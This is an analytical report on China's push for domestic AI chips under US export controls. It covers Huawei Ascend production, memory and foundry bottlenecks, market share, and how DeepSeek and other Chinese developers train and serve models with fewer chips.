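The Chinese government had chosen self-reliance well before the sanctions on AI chips, so part of the trend would probably have happened without them. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces the scientific papers behind patents filed in China. By 2025 those patents were more likely to draw on Chinese science than on science from any other country. The use of Chinese science rose broadly, which points to the general growth of Chinese research. But patents only show where ideas come from, and a country may know how an advanced chip works without being able to make it.

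Sanctions had a clearer effect on what companies bought. According to Chan, Nvidia still had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, eight years after the 2014 plan, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41%. Chan argues that American action put an existing effort "into high gear", first with the Trump administration's measures against Huawei and then with the controls of 2022 and 2023. Fear of a cut-off alone doesn't explain this change in market share. Washington had already barred Nvidia's better chips, so companies had to buy something else, and Chinese chips were also improving.

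When H200 sales reopened in 2026, many Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing held back most purchases. This suggests that after three rounds of restrictions many companies still thought Nvidia was worth the risk, and that official instructions account for much of the recent shift to domestic chips. But this is only a partial test of what companies prefer, because Chinese chips are in short supply and a company that needs compute may buy from anyone who has it. Companies that ordered Nvidia chips might also buy Huawei's if there were enough of them.

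Restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory discourage the switch to domestic chips by making them scarcer and more expensive, which raises C. If the extra cost in the example rises from 40 to 70, the threshold rises from 20% to 35%. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that a memory shortage would limit Huawei to about 300,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, when it could otherwise make more than 5 million. Huawei has since planned to make 750,000 of its newer 950PR chips, so the forecast probably exaggerated the effect. Even so, American policy has made Chinese chips harder to produce while increasing demand for them.

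*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarizes a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up innovation in the rival country and very lenient ones let evasion continue, so the most effective controls lie in between. The model alone can't show whether the actual controls are too strict.

Relaxing the controls would bring customers back only if they expected the change to last. Bresnick argues that a pause would not change Beijing's course, because Chinese leaders know Washington could restore the restrictions at any time. The recent reversals over the H20, and the end of H200 shipments within a year of their approval, have given Chinese buyers reason to doubt that any relaxation would last.

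## How close is China to making its own AI chips in quantity?

Chinese companies now supply most of the AI chips sold in China. But in 2026 Huawei, the largest of them, will produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and about a third of its chips will use foreign memory that Chinese buyers stockpiled or smuggled. Output should grow as Chinese factories make more memory, though probably not fast enough to catch up with Nvidia before 2030.

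### Four times the chips, seven times the power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips that year, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s.

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei (5.9 / 1.5). The average Nvidia chip is also about seven times as powerful, at 3.9 H100e against 0.59 for the average Ascend. Together, these differences mean Nvidia makes roughly 25 times as much compute. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, Huawei makes 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

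Epoch AI reached the 1.5 million figure by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column of the table is calculated from Epoch AI's ratings of each chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100e (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
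| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The smuggling figures are much less certain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory, and calls them speculative.

### Why large dies fail

Without EUV machines, SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the process used for Nvidia's newest chip. Its next process, which Huawei will probably use for the Ascend 970 in 2028, should fit only about 20% more. Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' speed between the 950 and the 970, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

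Larger dies are harder to make because defects are scattered across the wafer, and a bigger die is more likely to contain one. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area, the share of dies that work is roughly:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those chips work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18% for the Ascend 910C's two 665-square-millimetre dies and 35% for the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. Shrinking the dies from 665 to 400 square millimetres would roughly double the share of each wafer that ends up in working chips.

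SMIC's yields are not public. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of less than 50% for its 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% at TSMC. SMIC also takes longer to make chips. JP Morgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, against about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

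The Ascend 950's smaller dies give it about a third less processing power than its predecessor, the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire (2025) took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or even all of the earlier dies. Epoch AI's explanation is compatible with that, since a foundry with poor yields gets more working chips from small dies.

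Analysts disagree about whether SMIC's capacity is holding Huawei back. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, think it is the most immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity and that memory would run short first.

A rough calculation supports Patel and colleagues. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 35% yield, about 50 would work, enough for 25 chips with two dies each. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 43,000 wafers, or fewer than 4,000 a month. Estimates of SMIC's most advanced capacity range from under 20,000 wafers a month to about 50,000. Huawei can probably get the dies it needs, but it also orders phone chips from the same lines, and smaller designers have to compete for the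 remaining capacity.

### The memory shortage

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiled foreign HBM in 2026. After that, Chinese chipmakers will depend on smuggling and on domestic producers, mainly CXMT.

CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, which makes up most of the HBM now sold, by the end of 2026. Only 20–30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Yields are low partly because HBM is made of stacked layers, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 95% chance of working, only 54% of stacks will work.

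CXMT is going ahead because its customers have few other options. Since the controls began, Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought HBM on the grey market at several times the foreign price. Patel and colleagues point out that during trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

Chinese chip designers Cambricon and T-Head, which is part of Alibaba, are testing CXMT's new memory and hope in 2027 to sell chips that use it, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers* (2026). People familiar with CXMT say it is three to five years behind the leaders. CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it listed in Shanghai in July, which gives it money to expand.

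Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It assumed that CXMT would increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month in 2028, and that Huawei would get 65–75% of the output. On those assumptions, Huawei would make the equivalent of almost 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

That share is so low because Huawei would have less usable HBM than Nvidia and get less compute from each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei would have from Chinese suppliers and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the total gap is nearly 200-fold. By 2028, the memory gap falls to 11-fold, but Nvidia's faster chips get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100-fold.

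The 1% forecast is a minimum for Huawei because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips that use slower memory. Together with the foreign stockpile, these raise Huawei from about 0.5% of Nvidia's compute to nearly 4% in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11%.

Huawei is getting around the shortage mainly by saving HBM for one version of the Ascend 950, the 950DT, which handles training and decode. Its memory moves data at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR, which handles prefill. Huawei says both use its own HBM, but Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM to work. If Epoch AI is right, half of this year's Ascends need no HBM.

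### Software

Huawei's CANN software is more than a decade younger than Nvidia's CUDA. Developers complain of crashes and poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei sends engineers to large customers to help move their code. The 910C's specifications give it about 76% of an H100's speed, but DeepSeek researchers measured 60%, according to McGuire.

Better software can make the same chips much faster. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. Chinese developers are short of compute, so they have a strong reason to tune their code to Ascend chips. The faults they find help Huawei improve CANN and design its next chip. Nvidia improved its software in the same way, by working with leading AI companies.

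It is hard to tell how widely developers use CANN. Tom's Hardware reported in May that it had more than four million developers, but in September Huawei counted 5,270 active each month, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. The first figure presumably includes everyone who ever registered.

### Clusters of weaker chips

Each of the 384 Ascend 910C chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix system can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others, compared with 900 gigabytes for each of the 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. The Huawei system does less than twice as much arithmetic as the Nvidia rack but draws nearly four times the power, so it uses at least twice as much electricity for the same work.

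Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, will link up to 8,192 chips. At that size, the chips can no longer all communicate with each other at full speed. Data travelling between distant chips passes through several shared switches, where it may have to queue. The design works well only if the software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

Huawei's large chip clusters are better suited to mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives each chip less to store and run, and the messages between chips are short, so slower links matter less. Epoch AI considers these clusters Huawei's most competitive product, but says Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to judge them.

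Clusters also don't add to the supply of chips. A single 8,192-chip system would use about one fortieth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000, half of the expected total.

### Stacked logic

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one logic die on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. Two layers hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and signals can travel a short distance vertically instead of a long way across the chip. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process this way by 2031, although the chips would use more power, cost more and have lower yields than true 1.4-nanometre ones.

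China is well placed to try stacking dies. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and Washington does not restrict most of the machines that bond dies together. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. It reports that its first stacked phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor and can either use 41% less power or run 13% faster.

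AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone dies and 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies work, so about half of two-layer phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of AI stacks. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip. Epoch AI does not expect a stacked Ascend until the 990 in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack dies made on a much denser process.

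### The new roadmap and higher prices

On 17 September 2026 Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late 2027 (*Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, 2026). The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, with each generation roughly twice as fast as the last. The 960DT should therefore roughly match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, more than four years after the H100 began shipping.

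Epoch AI's study, published before this change, projected that the gap between the two companies' best chips would grow from about sevenfold to 17.5-fold in 2027, when the comparison would be between Nvidia's Rubin and the Ascend 950. With a 960DT instead, the gap would be about ninefold. Huawei's total output of compute would grow less than this suggests, because a faster chip needs more memory. If the 960DT uses twice as much HBM as the 950DT, a fixed supply of HBM will be enough for half as many chips, with the same total compute.

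Huawei also announced a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026), although it had earlier planned to use 15,488. The smaller size could be due to a shortage of chips or the difficulty of networking so many. Huawei's chairman did not say how the company would increase production.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory is already raising chip prices. Huawei's quoted price for the 950DT rose by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The Straits Times put the rise at 60%. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

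Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300, however. At October's black-market server prices, an H200 cost about 750,000 yuan. It does about twice as much arithmetic as a 950DT for three times the price, so Huawei's chip is still the cheaper way to buy compute in China.

### Other Chinese makers

Chinese buyers bought about 4 million AI chips in 2025, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Nvidia sold 2.2 million of them and Huawei 812,000. T-Head came third with 265,000, followed by the American company AMD. Cambricon and Kunlunxin sold 116,000 each.

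Cambricon's revenue doubled in the first half of 2026 to 6 billion yuan ($890 million), according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). Cambricon is ByteDance's second-largest Chinese chip supplier, after Huawei. The third-largest, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled the number of chips it plans to deliver to ByteDance in 2026 to 100,000, partly by handing over chips it had meant to use itself. Both companies and MetaX, another chip designer, have raised their prices.

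These companies add to China's total output, but they also need SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as these companies grow.

### 90% of one market, 1% of another company's output

In June 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese chips would take 79% of China's AI server market this year, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). That included 23% for chips that internet companies design for themselves. By August TrendForce expected Chinese makers to take about 90% of China's AI chip market.

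This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output, while TrendForce measures Chinese companies' share of sales in China, where the US and Chinese governments have shut out most foreign competitors.

Chinese makers' market share can also rise without them making more chips. In 2025 they sold about 1.64 million AI chips in China, and foreign makers sold about 2.36 million. If foreign sales fell to 180,000 and Chinese sales stayed the same, the Chinese share would rise from 41% to 90%, but China would be buying less than half as many chips.

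TrendForce expects Chinese makers' shipments of high-end AI chips to rise by more than 83% in 2026. If sales of all their AI chips grew at that rate, they would sell about 3 million. If that were 90% of the Chinese market, the total would be about 3.3 million chips, fewer than in 2025. The chips sold could still provide more computing power in total, because some of the Nvidia chips sold in 2025 were H20s, which are much weaker than an Ascend 950.

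### The case for faster progress

Past forecasts have sometimes been too low. In December 2025 McGuire called 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips in 2025 a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, but data from Epoch AI and TrendForce now put the number at about that level. McGuire also concluded that Huawei would make only 2% as much compute as Nvidia in 2027, even if it produced 4 million Ascends. That conclusion is less affected because it did not depend on low production.

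SMIC's expansion is the main reason to expect higher output. China aims to raise its production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips from under 20,000 wafers a month to about 100,000 within one to two years, and to add a further 500,000 by 2030, according to the newspaper Nikkei, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues say it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

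SMIC also has more money to invest. Its profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). That article, in the state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who consider the move to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does. But SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment before it could get the supporting equipment, so the machines might not form working production lines that year.

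More processor wafers would not give Huawei many more of its best chips until the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) catches up. In an optimistic case estimated by Epoch AI, China's memory makers would devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM by the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times this year's output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

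China is also trying to replace the foreign machines in its chip factories. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by shining light through a film of water. SMIC uses machines of this type for its most advanced chips. Chinese versions would make SMIC less vulnerable to a ban on foreign machines or repairs, but would not let it make denser circuits.

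To make its own AI chips in quantity, China needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Huawei coordinated the suppliers for a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which former ASML engineers helped complete by early 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China's Project Manhattan?*, a summary of a Reuters investigation. The machine produces EUV light but has not made working chips, and its precision optics remain a serious problem. Officials reportedly aim for working chips between 2028 and 2030.

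A Chinese start-up has since shown an EUV light source that produces 15 watts, according to *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* in Tom's Hardware. The sources in ASML's commercial machines produce several hundred watts, and a dimmer source exposes fewer wafers an hour. About 90% of the start-up's components are Chinese, so it could keep working on the design if foreign suppliers cut it off.

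## How do Chinese developers build strong models with fewer chips?

Chinese developers have cut the computation and memory a model needs to process each token of text. DeepSeek's largest model uses about 3% of its parameters for any one token. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many give their models away, which lets other companies supply the chips to run them. DeepSeek now serves many of its users on Huawei chips, but it probably used Nvidia chips for the most demanding part of the training.

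### Three per cent of the parameters

DeepSeek's two V4 models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of V4-Pro, the larger one, has 384 experts, or small networks, and picks six for each token, plus one that every token uses, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, work similarly, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026).

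| Model | Total parameters | Active for each token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 3.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

For V4-Pro, 49 billion divided by 1.6 trillion is about 0.03. The small share saves arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, and V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens:

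6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

If every parameter were used each time, the total would be about 3.2 × 10²⁶, or 33 times as much. The rule gives only a rough estimate because it leaves out some of the work, such as moving data between chips.

Using only a small share of the parameters for each token does not save memory, because all the experts must stay loaded in case they are needed for the next one. At half a byte each, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least six of them to hold the model, before storing any data for users' requests.

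The design also needs fast links, because the experts sit on different chips and a token's data must travel between them at each of the model's 61 layers. DeepSeek keeps the chips working during most of the transfer time by dividing the experts into small groups and calculating with one group while the data for the next is on its way. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast.

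DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip does about 1,034 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has links of up to 2,000 gigabytes per second, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. By DeepSeek's ratio, it needs only about 170 gigabytes per second. Within a well-connected cluster, link speed should not limit the chip at this step, though traffic between distant chips can still queue.

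A better design can also make a smaller model stronger. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal tests with about a third as many active parameters, although it did worse on one coding test and one mathematics test. DeepSeek had also improved its training data, so the design does not account for the whole improvement.

### Shorter numbers and cheaper attention

Storing a parameter in fewer bits makes it less exact, but it takes up less memory and moves faster. DeepSeek trains its models mainly with 8-bit numbers and stores V4's experts in 4 bits. To limit the damage from rounding, it runs the last part of training with the rounded numbers, so the model adapts to them. Current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so for now 4-bit storage saves only memory and the time spent fetching data.

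Attention is the step in which a model uses earlier text to work out the next token. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. The model also keeps a record of the earlier tokens, called the KV cache, in fast memory, and this record grows with the text.

V4 alternates two kinds of attention that need less computation than standard attention. One merges every four tokens into a single record and uses only the most relevant records. V4-Pro uses 1,024, out of 250,000 in a million-token text. The other merges every 128 tokens and uses all the records, about 7,800 for a text of that length. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens in full, since recent text usually matters most.

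With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for its records, even though it activates a third more parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic and 7% as much memory as V3.2. The savings are smaller in short conversations, where attention is a smaller part of the work. They matter most for AI agents, which may work through a large body of code for hours.

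### Separate chips for the prompt and the answer

Arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip can process a prompt (prefill), and memory speed limits how fast it can generate the answer (decode), so a chip that does both wastes some of its capacity in each. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a later version of the smaller model, describes how the company runs prefill, decode and image processing on separate chips so that it can add chips to whichever stage is short of them. DeepSeek also saves processed prompts on disk. When a new request begins with the same text, such as a long document that a user has already uploaded, the chips load the saved version instead of processing the text again.

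This kind of engineering has narrowed the gap in speed between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. According to TecnoAndroid, Huawei's 950DT has 17% of the peak arithmetic speed of a Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system but half its memory speed. Late in 2026, DeepSeek rewrote its software for the 950DT and spread the experts over 64 chips instead of 32. This raised each chip's output from 2,469 generated tokens per second to about 6,800, roughly 30% of Blackwell's rate. Each chip processes prompts at about a third of Blackwell's rate. Serving users therefore takes about three 950DTs for each Blackwell chip, rather than the six that peak arithmetic speed would suggest.

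DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers can use them too, and they have more chips. The methods help a Chinese company get more from each chip, but give it only a temporary advantage over rivals that can adopt them.

### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek trained V3, which it described in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*. In its report on V3, DeepSeek suggested that chipmakers add separate hardware for communication to free the main processor for training. R1 followed in January 2025 and is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek also trained R1 on Nvidia chips.

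The longer a model's reasoning, the more computation attention takes, which is one reason DeepSeek concentrated on attention in V3.2 and V4. It released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and an updated V4-Flash on 31 July. The update had the same design and size as the preview but more post-training, and DeepSeek reported that it beat the preview of the much larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September.

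### Which chips trained V4?

A model described as "trained on Ascend" may have used Ascend chips for pre-training, post-training or both. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers refine it with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Much of post-training consists of generating and scoring answers, so its demands on chips are similar to those of inference. Pre-training requires thousands of chips to update one model in sync, and a single slow or broken machine can hold up the rest.

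When V4 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train it. Huawei said only that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, as Baptista reported for Reuters, and did not specify which stage. DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek is unlikely to have pre-trained V4 on Huawei's chips. The 950DT, the version meant for training, was due only in the last quarter of 2026, months after V4. The older 910C does not support the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times in September 2026, still described DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals as relying largely on Nvidia for training.

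Before V4's release, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned Blackwell chips in mainland China. The official also predicted that DeepSeek might remove the technical traces and credit Huawei, according to Firstpost. The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель*, a Russian account of the interview, noted that the official did not explain how Washington knew or how DeepSeek got the chips. Both governments had something to gain from their version, since a Huawei success supports Beijing's case for self-reliance and a smuggling story supports Washington's case for stricter enforcement.

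The evidence for Huawei chips in post-training is stronger. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that this is enough to serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training. Huawei and others also post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. That project started from the finished model, so it is evidence of what the chips can do, but not of how DeepSeek made V4.

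| Stage | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Probably Nvidia | Bloomberg's reporting, the US official's allegation and the limits of Huawei's chips; DeepSeek has not confirmed it |
| Post-training | Probably Huawei in part, for V4-Flash | Huawei's statement, which did not name the stage |
| Inference | Huawei and Nvidia | DeepSeek's published software and operating data for V4.1-Flash |

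The last row is the best documented. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950 chips for large numbers of users, according to the state-run Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. The software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and DeepSeek's operating data compare the hourly revenue of the two kinds of chip. This suggests DeepSeek uses some Blackwells itself, whether rented or smuggled.

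Developers can pre-train models on Chinese chips. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them without returning to an earlier saved version of the model. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find this plausible and estimate that the run took about 33 days, probably on chips like the Ascend 910B. LongCat 2.0 is competent but well below the frontier. Meituan has not published how efficiently the cluster ran.

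### The 160,000-chip site

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That is ten times as many chips as Liang described to investors. Together they would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Huawei's whole Horinger site has now. The data centre would be in Ulanqab, could open in part in late 2027 or early 2028, and would eventually draw about one gigawatt, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Because Huawei's output is limited, delivery could take more than a year, so many of the chips may arrive after Huawei launches their successor, the 960DT.

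In September, the plan was to use these chips only for inference. In November, the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) gives the date as 2027. DeepSeek may have changed its plan, or it may intend to train V5 on other Ascend chips.

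Training V5 this way would take many more chips or much more time than using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the GB300, a Blackwell chip, matches about three 950DTs for inference but eight to ten for training. On their figures, 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146) to pre-train a model of Kimi K3's size, while 50,000 GB300s could in theory take about five. The final run may also use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model, because researchers first test many designs at smaller scale.

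### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely do it with their own models. For V4, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then combined them into one model. The student writes an answer, and at each token the training software compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the specialists. The quantity it reduces is:

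loss = Σ wᵢ × D(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

D measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of teacher *i*, and wᵢ is the weight given to that teacher. This method requires each teacher's probabilities for more than 100,000 possible tokens at every step. A company has these for its own models, but a customer of a closed American model normally sees only the text of its answers. A rival can still train on a large number of those answers, though it learns less from each.

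Those answers can teach the student how the teacher approaches a problem and lays out a solution. They don't give the student the teacher's parameters, and the student still needs its own pre-training. But the reinforcement learning that follows uses a lot of compute to generate attempts, many of which fail, and a developer who copies good answers can skip some of that work. In effect, the American company's chips have already done it, so access to American models can partly make up for a lack of American chips.

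OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. The US official who alleged that DeepSeek had used Blackwells also said the new model had probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Insider. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded by criticising the drawing of "ideological boundaries" and the excessive use of export controls, which does not address the distillation claim. In its account of V4's distillation, DeepSeek names only its own specialist models as teachers. It describes their training examples as high-quality data for each subject, which leaves open whether they included answers from American models.

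Outside tests can't settle whether a model learned from a rival's answers or from its developer's own work, because either could produce the same high benchmark score. A model that uses a rival's favourite phrases, or gives the rival's name as its own, may have picked them up from the web, where chatbot text is common. DeepSeek filters mass-produced text out of its web data, but no filter catches everything. Chinese models' lag of several months would be expected if their developers copied American models after release, but also if they had less compute.

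American companies have better evidence in their own account records, which can show someone collecting answers on a large scale. But the records would not show how much those answers improved a particular model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the answers, which only the accused company could do.

### Why so many Chinese models are open

A company that releases a model's weights loses some paying customers, but it can win users abroad who would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found from scientific papers that American researchers use Chinese open models about as much as Chinese researchers do. US patents hardly mention these models, but that may reflect lawyers' caution more than a lack of use, since researchers at American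 companies do cite them in papers.

Outside developers also adapt and improve open models. Jin and colleagues found that the best of these adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases in every size class. The advantage was largest for small models, which more people can afford to retrain.

Chinese companies also have too little compute to serve everyone who wants their models. DeepSeek says a shortage of high-end chips limits its V4-Pro service, and it expects to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrive in quantity, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). When DeepSeek tested V4 against Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, it left some results blank because their services were too busy to respond. GPT-5.4 also failed to respond to many of DeepSeek's requests, so the shortage is not limited to China. But if a Chinese model's weights are open, a foreign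 cloud company can run it on Nvidia chips that the model's developer is not allowed to buy.

Publishing software also supports self-reliance. A small Chinese company that wants to use Huawei's chips can now start from DeepSeek's code, which makes it easier to leave Nvidia.

### Did sanctions cause the turn to open models?

Jin and colleagues studied GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before and after major US policy decisions. They counted forks, the copies that developers make of a project in order to change it. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The gap was widest after export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute.

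The effect is small, at about one extra copy per project every eight weeks. The comparison with American developers accounts for worldwide growth in AI interest, but not for changes specific to China, such as new government support. It also measures how many developers use open models, while the claim is about why companies release them. Jin and colleagues describe the result as an association, not a proven cause.

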